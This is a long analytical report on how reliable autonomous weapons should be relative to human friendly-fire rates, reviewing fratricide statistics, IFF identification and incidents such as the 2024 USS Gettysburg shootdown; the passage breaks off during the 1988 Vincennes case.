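# How reliable autonomous lethal weapons should be, measured against human friendly-fire rates

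## Friendly fire, autonomous weapons and the question of a bar

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is the unintended killing or wounding of a force's own or allied personnel by its own side's weapons. Autonomous weapon systems, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator, can also cause it. A government that fields them has to decide, openly or by default, how often it will accept such mistakes. One obvious way is to let a weapon fire on its own only if it hits friendly personnel less often than the people who would otherwise do the shooting. The first step in making this a bar that testers can check is to define its terms.

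### What counts as friendly fire

Friendly fire has no universal definition. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a range of them. The broadest definitions count anyone hurt by a weapon from their own side, unless they were firing it themselves. A faulty artillery shell that falls short onto friendly troops is then friendly fire, while a shell that bursts in the gun and kills the soldier firing it is an accident. The narrowest definitions count only deliberate shots at a target the shooter mistakes for the enemy. The Office excluded purely mechanical failures and counted everything else. It thought the choice made little practical difference, because few cases come from equipment failure alone.

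The choice of definition matters a good deal for a machine that picks its own targets. Older Army definitions depend on the shooter's state of mind. *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, a chapter of a US military newsletter for trainers, quotes one that requires "the intent to kill the enemy". Software has no intent in that sense. When a coding fault makes a program label a friendly helicopter as hostile, the event is both a malfunction and a misidentification. A rule that excludes malfunctions would let a developer leave many of a weapon's worst errors out of the count.

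The Pentagon's current wording avoids this problem. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) defines friendly fire as US or friendly forces "mistakenly or accidentally" killing or wounding their own side while fighting an enemy, or while firing at what they think is one. Either word could describe a software fault. The definition also covers contractors and aid workers operating alongside the troops, and incidents that only damage equipment.

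Friendly fire does not include some related events. If a rifle goes off in a barracks and kills a soldier, the death is an ordinary accident because nobody was firing at a real or supposed enemy. Deliberate killing is a crime. The encyclopedia entry *Friendly Fire* excludes intentional fire on friendly troops from the term, and the Pentagon exempts murder from its mishap rules. Harm to civilians is a separate subject, covered by the Department of Defense instruction *DoDI 3000.17* (2023).

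The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, but it has no comparable rule about mistaken fire on one's own troops. Friendly fire is mainly a matter of military safety and command. After an incident, one set of American investigators looks for causes to prevent a repeat, and a second, independent set establishes the facts for any litigation or discipline. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), calls reliability essential both for protecting civilians under the law and for military command and control. But a weapon could be good at avoiding one kind of harm and bad at avoiding the other, so a bar for fratricide cannot replace a bar for civilian harm.

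### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its software compares sensor data with a general target profile. The person does not know in advance which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. For example, some loitering munitions, which are a cross between a missile and a drone, circle until they detect radio signals typical of an enemy radar, then attack the source. A fire sprinkler works similarly, in that a person installs it and heat later triggers it. Most existing autonomous weapons follow simple fixed rules and do not use machine learning.

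A semi-autonomous weapon does part of the job, then waits for a person to act. Several countries have sentry guns on their borders that find and select human targets but need a person's authorization to fire. A supervised weapon keeps operating unless somebody stops it. For example, defensive guns on ships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically while an operator watches, able to stop the guns.

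The practical difference is that the ship's gun fires if the operator does nothing, and the sentry gun does not. Both are forms of supervised automation, in which a machine identifies or engages targets while a person watches and can approve or stop it. According to the ICRC, the person needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working link or control to supervise effectively. A gun that defends against a missile seconds from impact may leave very little time to intervene. Even when all three requirements are met, operators tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, which is known as automation bias.

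These categories are not fully settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons. One weapon can also have several modes. The same air defense system may wait for approval in the morning and fire by itself in the afternoon. This is a reason to set a reliability bar for how a force uses a weapon rather than for the weapon model.

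### An engagement, step by step

An engagement is one decision to fire on one object or group, together with the firing. A missile battery guarding an airfield, for example, first detects a radar echo that might be an aircraft, a flock of birds or electronic noise. It then tracks the echo by joining successive returns into a path with a speed, heading and height. If two aircraft cross, the software may join the wrong returns and attach one aircraft's label to the other.

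The next step is combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral. The Office of Technology Assessment breaks this into narrower questions, using the example of a blob in a tank's thermal sight. Is it a vehicle or a warm rock? Does it have wheels or tracks? Is it a tank or a troop carrier? Was it made domestically or abroad, and if abroad, does it belong to an ally or the enemy? An error in one answer carries over to the later ones. The last question can be the hardest, since allies and enemies sometimes own the same equipment.

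Shooters answer these questions partly from direct evidence about the object and partly from knowing where friendly units should be and which way they should be heading. The second kind of knowledge is powerful, but it predictably fails when a friendly unit gets lost, because a unit that appears where only enemies should be looks hostile. Pilots and gunners also use a shortcut known informally as "guilt by association", treating an aircraft that flies with a known enemy as an enemy too. This is usually right, but it fails when the second aircraft is a friendly fighter chasing the first.

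Identification is seldom certain, so rules of engagement specify what to do when doubt remains. The same evidence can justify firing in one situation but not in another. Fighters defending an aircraft carrier assume that an unknown aircraft heading for the ship is hostile until there is evidence otherwise, because a single attacker could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area, with more layers of defense behind them, hold their fire until they have positive evidence of an enemy. Human crews make some of this adjustment on the spot. People who feel in danger demand less proof, and gunners who have just come under air attack are more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. For an autonomous weapon, people have to set the rule in software beforehand, for situations they can only partly foresee.

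Firing is the most dependable step. Modern munitions nearly always go where the shooter aims them, and in most cases the error is in the aim.

Because the steps form a chain, an accident usually requires several of them to fail, and fixing any one may prevent it. The Office cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide vanished if forces had either perfect knowledge of everyone's position or perfect identification equipment. Two vendors could each truthfully claim to prevent 75 percent of cases, one with better navigation and the other with better identification, because they would largely be counting the same cases. Claims for a better AI classifier deserve the same caution, since its accuracy on pictures of vehicles concerns only one step and the fratricide rate depends on all of them.

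### What IFF can prove

Radar can detect an object at night or behind cloud, but it cannot show whose it is. The standard remedy is IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a device called an interrogator sends a coded radio signal to a craft. A correct coded reply from the craft's transponder counts as proof that it is friendly. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam, so the operator can tell which echo on the screen the reply belongs to.

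The Mark XII identification system, which American aircraft and ships carried when the Office of Technology Assessment described it in 1993, uses an interrogator that transmits short pulses at 1.03 gigahertz and a transponder that replies at 1.09. In the ordinary modes, which civilian air traffic control also uses, the gap between two pulses identifies the question. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, allowing 2¹² = 4,096 different answers. An enemy can easily abuse this scheme by sending a valid question to make friendly aircraft give away their positions, or by copying a valid answer to pass as a friend. The military therefore added an encrypted mode, in which up to 32 pulses carry a coded message showing that the question comes from a friendly source. A transponder that cannot validate the message does not reply.

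A correct reply in the encrypted mode is therefore strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy because it has many other possible causes. The transponder may have broken down, or the crew may have switched it off. Someone may have loaded the wrong code (Mark XII keys were set by hand from a printed list). An ally may fly with incompatible equipment, the enemy may be jamming the frequency, and airliners have no military encryption. In the Office's view, cooperative systems of this kind can identify only friends, and everything else remains unknown.

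An invented example shows how often the inference can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass a battery, 10 of them hostile, and the transponders of 2 percent of the friendly ones fail. The 10 hostile aircraft and about 20 friendly ones would be silent. If the battery fired at every silent aircraft, about two-thirds of its targets would be friendly, even though 98 percent of the friendly transponders worked.

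A force needs evidence that does not depend on the target's cooperation to pick enemies out of the unknowns, such as the target's radar frequency, engine type or shape. AI image recognition can provide this kind of evidence. It matters most on the ground, where identification equipment has historically lagged behind that of aircraft and civilians have no transponders.

### Why the bar matters now

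On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the US armed forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a team named Project Agincourt would spend a year preparing it. A Senate committee's defense bill had proposed a similar command in June, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. By early October, the Army had already set up its own autonomy command, as Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*.

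The joint command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for a first working version (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money depends on a bill whose passage is in doubt.

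Project Agincourt's stated goals are mostly about speed and cost. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and that the project's leaders plan to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a fielded solution. The same leaders wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but neither the mission nor the measure of success includes an error rate. This is weak evidence about how carefully the Pentagon will test, because its testing rules are in other documents, including directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and many unmanned systems have a remote pilot who aims them. Still, an organization that measures its success by speed has good reason to want a reliability bar set before the weapons arrive, since it will be under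 pressure to lower the bar afterward.

Setting one means answering three questions: what counts as an error, whose performance is the yardstick, and what evidence is enough.

A weapon can make two kinds of error, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A false engagement is firing on something that is not a valid target, and a missed threat is failing to fire on a real enemy that may then do harm. A weapon that never fires causes no friendly-fire deaths but misses every threat. The Office of Technology Assessment drew this trade-off as a curve in which tighter precautions reduce losses to friendly fire but increase losses to the enemy, and total losses are lowest at an intermediate level of precaution.

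A machine's error rate is compared with a human baseline, meaning the measured human error rate, but that rate varies among operators. In air defense training, the crews of the shortest-range guns misidentify aircraft most often, because a jet is already very close before they can shoot. A machine that only has to beat those crews has an easier standard to meet than one that replaces operators with several minutes to check. The historical record is also unreliable, since many friendly-fire casualties went unrecognized or unreported, and historians still disagree about how common they were.

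The ICRC separates reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon can have a low failure rate overall and still fail every time it encounters, for example, an allied vehicle that was missing from its training data. The public evidence on human friendly fire also has gaps. Under Department of Defense rules, safety investigators' findings about the causes of an incident are privileged and largely closed to people outside the military, who must check any claim of "better than humans" against the legal investigations and whatever else the services release.

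## How often armed forces kill their own

Most published figures on human friendly fire give the fratricide share, which is the percentage of a force's casualties caused by friendly fire. For decades, military writers put it at about 2 percent. In the early 1990s, American researchers used wartime medical records to estimate it at between 10 and 20 percent. The newer estimates rest on much better evidence, but they do not measure how often a person who decides to fire picks the wrong target, which is the rate needed to set a reliability standard for autonomous weapons.

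### Where 2 percent came from

Writers who use the low figure usually cite *Amicicide* (1982), by the US Army officer Charles Shrader. *Amicicide* collected 269 incidents from histories and official records, mostly involving American ground forces in the Second World War and Vietnam, and estimated that friendly fire accounted for "perhaps less than 2 percent" of casualties. Shrader called the study's conclusions highly speculative, with good reason. The study could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and written down, and no Army casualty reporting system had adequately provided for recording friendly fire separately.

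A few official statistics seemed to fit. Korean War records list 1,489 of about 90,800 battle casualties, or 1.6 percent, as caused by accidents with a force's own weapons. Records for Southeast Asia list 1,326 of 46,397 deaths from hostile action, or 2.9 percent, under "misadventure". Shrader did not know what either category included and treated the match as conjecture.

David Sa'adah, a doctor in the Army Surgeon General's office, traced the number to the First World War in his conference paper *Friendly Fire: Will We Get It Right This Time?* (1992). The French general Alexandre Percin had information from a 1915 survey of rear hospitals that attributed 2.2 percent of artillery wounds to French guns. Using that rate, he estimated that French guns had caused about 75,000 of France's 3.3 million artillery casualties. The rate came from early in the war and covered only artillery. Percin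 thought it was far too low, but used it because all sides in a dispute over French losses would accept it.

An American infantry textbook repeated the 75,000 figure without that warning. Shrader divided the figure by total French casualties, got 1.5 percent, and treated this as one more clue to the rate of friendly fire. Shrader later told a reporter that the 2 percent figure "wasn't by any means scientifically derived".

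### Surveys that traced each wound

Sa'adah proposed relying instead on combat casualty surveys, in which investigators examine every casualty in a defined fight and try to establish whose weapon caused each wound. This gives the percentage a proper denominator and can also reveal friendly fire that nobody suspected.

James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, made the first survey almost alone. It covers 18 days of jungle fighting on the Pacific island of New Georgia in 1943 and about four months in Burma in 1944 with Merrill's Marauders, an American infantry unit. Hopkins wanted to know whether body armor would help. He kept a diary of the casualties who passed through the battalion aid station, then interviewed survivors in the rest camps to fill the gaps. American weapons had caused 18 percent of the 370 casualties. That count included accidents, such as when a soldier's submachine gun went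 off because its trigger caught on a twig.

In early 1944, a medical team studied casualties in two US divisions defending a beachhead on Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. The team could check witnesses' accounts against X-rays, recovered bullets and autopsies. It attributed 219 of 1,788 casualties, or 12 percent, to American weapons. Allied weapons had killed 30 of the 99 allied dead it autopsied, or 30 percent. Autopsies may have revealed friendly fire that would otherwise have been missed, but the team chose which bodies to autopsy based on its workload and the bodies' condition, so those cases may also have been atypical.

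The largest survey covered 5,993 Army casualties from 1,867 engagements in Vietnam between 1967 and 1969. It was not designed to study friendly fire, so Sa'adah estimated the rate from the type of weapon that caused each casualty. Four types that were very unlikely to be in enemy hands (the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, artillery and the Claymore mine) together accounted for 11 percent of casualties.

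This method can overcount friendly fire because the enemy captured some M16s. A companion study of 11 men killed by M16 bullets attributed four of the deaths to friendly fire and one to an enemy sniper, and left the other six unclear. Sa'adah's estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out all 1,406 casualties from hand grenades and mortars, for which the published tables do not separate American weapons from enemy ones.

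Sa'adah recalculated the surveys' figures under the Army's definition at the time, which required an intent to hit the enemy, and compared them with figures from the 1991 Gulf War.

| Fight | Casualties examined | Friendly-fire share of deaths | Friendly-fire share of wounded | Overall share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 11% | 12% |
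| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 10% (of 500 autopsies) | not calculated | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 15% | 17% |

All four rows are American, and the older three come from Asia and the Pacific. A Canadian study of fragments that surgeons removed from casualties during Operation Veritable, a 1945 Allied offensive in Europe, estimated that Allied artillery alone caused between 7 and 21 percent of Allied casualties. That threefold range within a single operation suggests how uncertain even careful estimates are. The historian Dermot Rooney, who reports these figures in the Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), settles on about 15 percent.

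### The estimates of 10 to 20 percent

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that for friendly fire's share of losses, "15 to 20 percent may be the norm". This is higher than the Office's evidence supports. It relied mainly on Sa'adah's table, in which only the Gulf War has an overall share above 15 percent. The only source it cites for the 15 to 20 percent range is a set of unpublished reports on Vietnam, known from a press article. Elsewhere in the study, the Office says more cautiously that friendly fire made up at least 10 percent of losses wherever good data exist.

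A year later, Kenneth Steinweg, an Army colonel, arrived at 10 to 15 percent. Steinweg, in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, used the same surveys and added several smaller records:

- During the US expedition into Mexico in 1916, American guards shot 4 soldiers per 1,000, out of a total casualty rate of 41 per 1,000.
- A doctor's log from an American regiment in France in the spring of 1918 attributes at least 8 of 82 combat casualties to friendly fire.
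- In one regiment in Korea in July 1950, 3 of 44 bullet casualties came from friendly rifles or pistols.
- In Panama in 1989, friendly fire caused 3 of 23 American combat deaths and between 5 and 12 percent of the wounded.

These are all small samples that happened to survive, but they mostly agree with the larger surveys, and 10 to 15 percent is a reasonable summary of the American record. Steinweg also applied a 10 percent rate to American losses in the century's major wars and estimated about 177,000 friendly-fire casualties. That total is much less certain because it extrapolates from a few samples to millions of soldiers in very different kinds of fighting.

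Most friendly-fire rates recorded at the Army's training centers are below 10 percent, although Steinweg argued that the centers confirm the range. Soldiers and vehicles there fire coded laser pulses, and sensors record who hit whom. At the Joint Readiness Training Center, where infantry fight in wooded country, friendly fire caused about 7 percent of friendly casualties. At the National Training Center in the California desert, a RAND study of 83 battles found that friendly direct fire, meaning fire at a target the gunner can see, accounted for at least 1 percent of the vehicles that visiting units lost. In later records from the same center, friendly fire made up about 5 percent of the direct-fire hits and kills that the computer registered.

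Steinweg's figure of 11 percent from the desert center is the proportion of shots aimed at friendly forces, so it does not measure how often forces kill their own. Steinweg treats it as an average across all types of maneuver, but its source, the Army newsletter *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, reports a result of 10.9 percent "under some conditions" and warns that the computer captured only a fraction of all engagements.

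Some higher figures have less support. Sa'adah wrote that the true rate was five times the old 2 percent, "possibly ten times", but among the surveys only the Bougainville autopsies show a rate ten times as high. Percin seems to have favored 20 percent for French artillery, on the word of another general. Steinweg gives 100 percent for the 1943 landing on Kiska, an Alaskan island the Japanese had already left, where 28 Allied soldiers died. Shrader, however, attributes four of those deaths to Japanese mines and booby traps.

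### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

The Gulf War made friendly fire a public issue in the United States. It caused 35 of 148 American battle deaths, or 24 percent, and 107 of 615 killed and wounded, or 17 percent. (Some official counts, including the one in Sa'adah's table, have two fewer deaths, which barely changes the percentages.)

The Pentagon's explanations were that total losses were small, that investigators had been unusually thorough, and that the war ended before frontline troops could gain experience. The first two are sound, but the evidence for the third is thin. Sa'adah found no evidence in the surveys that friendly fire declines as troops gain experience. At sea, incidents even seem to have increased as the Second World War went on. *Analysis of Fratricide in United States Naval Surface and Submarine Forces* (Orloff, 1999) cites a count of 53 friendly-fire incidents in US naval operations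 during that war. About three-quarters of them happened in 1945, after three years of fighting, and 22 happened in the Okinawa campaign. Orloff attributes this to the intensity of combat. Because there was also far more shooting in 1945, a count of incidents cannot show whether experienced crews made fewer mistakes per engagement.

CNA (2018), an American research organization that analyzes military operations, attributes 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war to friendly fire. Such shares depend heavily on whether the total includes accidental deaths. Between March 21 and April 30, 2003, friendly fire killed 19 Americans, enemy action killed 90 and accidents killed 30, so friendly fire caused 17 percent of combat deaths but 14 percent of all deaths. British forces lost 6 people to friendly fire, 8 to the enemy and 17 to accidents. Friendly fire caused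 43 percent of their combat deaths but 18 percent of all their deaths.

Research since then has been sparse. Christopher Lawrence, director of the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, wrote in December 2025 that he knew of no definitive study of friendly-fire casualties since the Second World War.

### Why the share is a poor human baseline

The fratricide share depends heavily on things other than how well people choose their targets, so a figure such as 15 percent is a poor standard for autonomous weapons to beat.

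The share of deaths caused by friendly fire depends partly on the strength of the enemy. In the Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American battle deaths, or 24 percent. If the enemy had killed 1,000 Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 3.4 percent of the total, even if no gunner had made a better decision. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks its 1 percent figure for the National Training Center is low partly because the resident opposing force trains there all year and inflicts heavy losses on visiting units.

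Setting a target for the share of deaths caused by friendly fire would create a perverse incentive. Suppose a new weapon caused the same 35 friendly-fire deaths but missed so many threats that the enemy killed 313 soldiers instead of 113. The friendly-fire share would fall from 24 to 10 percent, although 200 more soldiers would have died.

The share of losses attributed to friendly fire also rises when investigators can trace the weapon. In the Gulf War, only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a detectable residue. Steinweg reports that friendly fire destroyed 77 percent of the combat vehicles the United States lost, which would have been hard to establish in an earlier war. In the Second World War, one American cruiser hit another 19 times, and the damaged ship's crew learned who had fired only from the green dye that the other ship used in its shells. Better tracing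 therefore makes recent forces look worse than older ones. The Gulf War count may still be too low because, as Sa'adah points out, the Pentagon did not say that it had established the source of fire for every casualty.

A third problem is that the share combines different mistakes. In the New Georgia and Burma survey, rifles caused 29 percent of the friendly-fire casualties, artillery 26 percent and mortars 23 percent. On Bougainville, mines caused 15 percent. In the Gulf War, direct fire between vehicles accounted for 12 of the Army's 15 incidents, and 11 of those 12 happened at night. A rifleman who shoots at a noise, an artillery observer who misreads a map and a tank gunner looking at a blurred thermal image are doing different jobs. An autonomous weapon would replace people in only some of these jobs, and an average across all of them is the wrong comparison for any single job.

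Finally, the share is based on casualties, and one wrong decision can cause many or none. The Pentagon's list of Gulf War friendly-fire incidents, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprints, has 28 entries, and only 19 involved casualties. In one of them, American tanks fired at night on other American tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, killing 6 soldiers and wounding 25. Those 31 soldiers were 29 percent of all the friendly-fire casualties of the war. If the shells had missed, the share would have been noticeably lower, although the gunners would have made the same error.

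The Army tried to solve the first of these problems by changing the denominator. Its 1992 newsletter, *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, proposed measuring failures against "total effective friendly engagements", meaning all the casualties that American forces inflicted on either side. With 107 casualties from friendly fire and a conservative estimate of 20,000 enemy casualties, the Gulf War rate is about 0.5 percent.

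This measure is closer to what a reliability bar needs, since it relates mistakes to successful shooting. But it still counts casualties rather than decisions, and enemy losses are very hard to establish. For one 60-day period in Korea, estimates ranged from equal losses on both sides to three enemy casualties for each friendly one. Steinweg adds that many enemy casualties do not belong in the calculation. An Iraqi soldier bombed 200 miles behind the front was never a target for American ground troops, so his death is no evidence of how well they tell friend from enemy. Sa'adah was harsher, and thought that using enemy casualties as the denominator would produce dishonest reports indefinitely, because nobody could ever complete the count.

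The Office of Technology Assessment saw a use for both measures. In a war between equals, relative losses help decide who wins, so it makes sense to compare friendly-fire casualties with enemy casualties. When victory is hardly in doubt and the aim is to keep casualties low, commanders can use friendly fire's share of their own losses to decide where to direct their efforts. Both measures track the burden of friendly fire on the force, but neither shows how well people identify targets.

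### What goes wrong before the shot

Even a good count of wrongful shootings would not separate the shooter's errors of judgment from other causes. British defense analysts examined ten friendly-fire incidents from operations between 1991 and 2003, relying largely on official inquiries. For each incident, they built a timeline and sorted every contributing factor, however minor, into one of 12 categories.

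An analysis of friendly-fire incidents found 200 contributing factors, or about 20 per incident. The most common were communications and information (42), command and control (27), procedures (27), misidentification (25), and cognitive factors such as workload and seeing what one expects (22). The rest were teamwork (15), preparation before deployment (14), situational awareness (10), physical and emotional states such as fatigue and fear (9), equipment (5), the environment (3) and the layout of vehicles (1).

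The ranking is rough because the analysts used their own judgment to assign factors and counted a trivial factor as much as a decisive one. They also warned that the low number for situational awareness (knowing where friendly and enemy units are) is misleading, because they often filed its causes under other headings. Still, an older Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam shows a similar pattern. It attributed 45 percent to poor coordination, 26 percent to misidentification, and the rest to inexperience and unknown factors.

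Mistakes by planners, commanders and radio operators account for a large part of human friendly fire. Many of these mistakes would also affect an autonomous weapon. If headquarters reports that no friendly units are in a valley when a lost platoon is there, the weapon starts with the same false information as a human gunner, though better image recognition may help.

### From casualties to decisions

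Friendly fire caused at least a tenth of the casualties in every fight in Sa'adah's table, and Sa'adah found that every type of weapon American troops carried or had in support had caused friendly-fire casualties. Human shooters therefore make enough mistakes that a machine could plausibly do better, and requiring that it never hit a friendly soldier would set a standard no army has met.

Calculating an error rate per decision would also require the number of times people fired. Judging how well shooters tell friend from enemy would require the number of times they had a friendly unit in their sights and correctly held fire, which armies seldom record. In one Gulf War case, a tank gunner saw through a thermal sight that two supposedly Iraqi vehicles had the hot wheels typical of American ones, and called out to hold fire. Nobody was hurt, so casualty tables don't include the decision. The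 British analysts wanted people to report near misses of this kind, as well as cases in which someone fires at friendly troops and misses, but they expected few people to admit to them.

Without a count of decisions to fire, the same number of friendly-fire incidents could reflect very different error rates. In the Gulf War, 19 such incidents killed or wounded someone. If American forces made 1,900 decisions to fire, one in 100 led to one of these incidents. If they made 190,000, the rate was one in 10,000. A machine that made such a mistake once in 1,000 engagements would be ten times better than people in the first case and ten times worse in the second.

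## Friendly fire when people made the decision

Casualty counts rarely explain why a shooter mistook a friend for an enemy. Investigations of single incidents are more useful because investigators record what information existed, how much of it reached the shooter and how the shooter interpreted it. Analysts can then ask whether a machine with the same information would also have fired. A few well-documented incidents are good evidence about causes, although they cannot give an error rate.

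### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The Gettysburg was directing air defense for the carrier's strike group, which was under attack from the Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation about a year later.

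The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the ships it was defending, according to the investigators' findings in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and had rejoined them three days before. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. The Gettysburg also took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the group launched that night. Several people in its combat information center, where the crew watches the sensors and controls the weapons, did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

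Two electronic systems, IFF and Link 16, should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. Link 16 is a data link over which friendly aircraft automatically broadcast their identity and position. Both systems had been failing for weeks. The IFF display sometimes showed stale replies, and the software sometimes did not match replies with the ship's other tracking data. The crew did not properly report these faults to their superiors, and the strike group did almost nothing about them.

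Air Force Times gives a timeline of the evening based on the investigation, in Greenwich time. The carrier launched its strikes at about 5 p.m. on December 21. Link 16 went down at about 6 and came back just after 9. The Houthis hit back earlier than the crew expected, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The switch surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors to raise concerns. The strike group faced a real threat and shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

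As the jets flew back, a new shift took over in the combat information center, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The main radar's coverage was reduced until shortly before the shooting because the ship's helicopter was landing. A radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar. Observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets therefore appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

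The Gettysburg fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." On the strike group's staff, a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had called an enemy missile. The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

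Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. The Associated Press reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew told investigators that it passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out, and ended up in the sea. Both accounts may be true, but it matters whether somebody aborted the missile, because human supervision then worked at the last moment, whereas otherwise the crew survived through luck and by accelerating quickly.

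### How much of it was the crew's fault

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. "Multiple data points" should have indicated that the jets were friendly. According to AP, the investigators largely blamed poorly trained sailors who relied too much on technology.

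Public accounts differ on how much the equipment contributed. The Navy's one-sentence summary of the causes, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but omits IFF and Link 16. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it describes a few paragraphs later. Navy officials were more open with reporters, saying that the IFF problem involved the software of Aegis, the computer system that links a warship's radar to its missiles, and that it was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

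The error in the recent record that looked most like a human one therefore involved a common-mode failure, a single fault that makes many systems fail in the same way at the same time. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region over the preceding two years, and most of them evidently coped with the fault or never met it in circumstances as bad as these.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the software in more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, the missile system automatically sends an IFF challenge before any launch and will not fire if the target returns a correct encrypted reply. But the software on the Gettysburg sometimes delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from the operators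 who identify aircraft by their radar emissions.

In this account, two people on the ship correctly identified the jet. One operator got a correct IFF reply from it before the helicopter landing, but the ship's radar then lost the jet, and when the radar found it again, somebody labeled it an incoming missile. A second operator recognized the jet's radar and reported it by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Either operator could have spoken up. A woman on the carrier said over the air defense radio that the jet was friendly, but she did not persist, and the crew missed it in the noise.

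Eyer's account fits what officials later said about IFF, though its details about individual operators remain unconfirmed. Eyer concluded that the faults had made the shooting "inevitable", while the investigators thought people at several levels could have prevented it. The investigators are more convincing, since even in Eyer's account a few spoken words might have stopped it.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

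On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters carried American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff who worked on an operation to protect Iraq's Kurds. The fighters were not under attack, and the slow helicopters posed no real danger to them.

The F-15 pilots expected to be the first aircraft into the no-fly zone that morning. Army helicopters often went in earlier, but the pilots' timetable did not list this flight. When the lead pilot detected the helicopters on radar, he challenged them with IFF in two modes. In one, the helicopters were using the code for flights over Turkey because their crews did not know that the zone had a different one. The other mode, which was encrypted, should still have worked, and Air Force investigators never established for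 certain why it failed.

Controllers on a radar plane had been tracking the helicopters, and at times their screens labeled them as friendly, but the controllers did not warn the fighters. The helicopter crews could not hear what was happening because they were on a different radio frequency.

The pilots then flew past the helicopters to look at them. The leader identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks had large external fuel tanks mounted on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds than training manual pictures would suggest. The leader asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman replied "Tally two", which means only that he could see two aircraft, but the leader took it as agreement. Each pilot fired one missile, about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

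### An airliner and a correct computer, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The victims were civilians, so this was not friendly fire, but the crew faced the same problem of identifying an aircraft on a screen. It is also the best-known case of people misreading correct data from a machine.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The plane flew toward the ship and did not answer radio warnings, and the crew decided it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting group, that the people watching the display thought the aircraft was descending to attack. But the ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF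 code.

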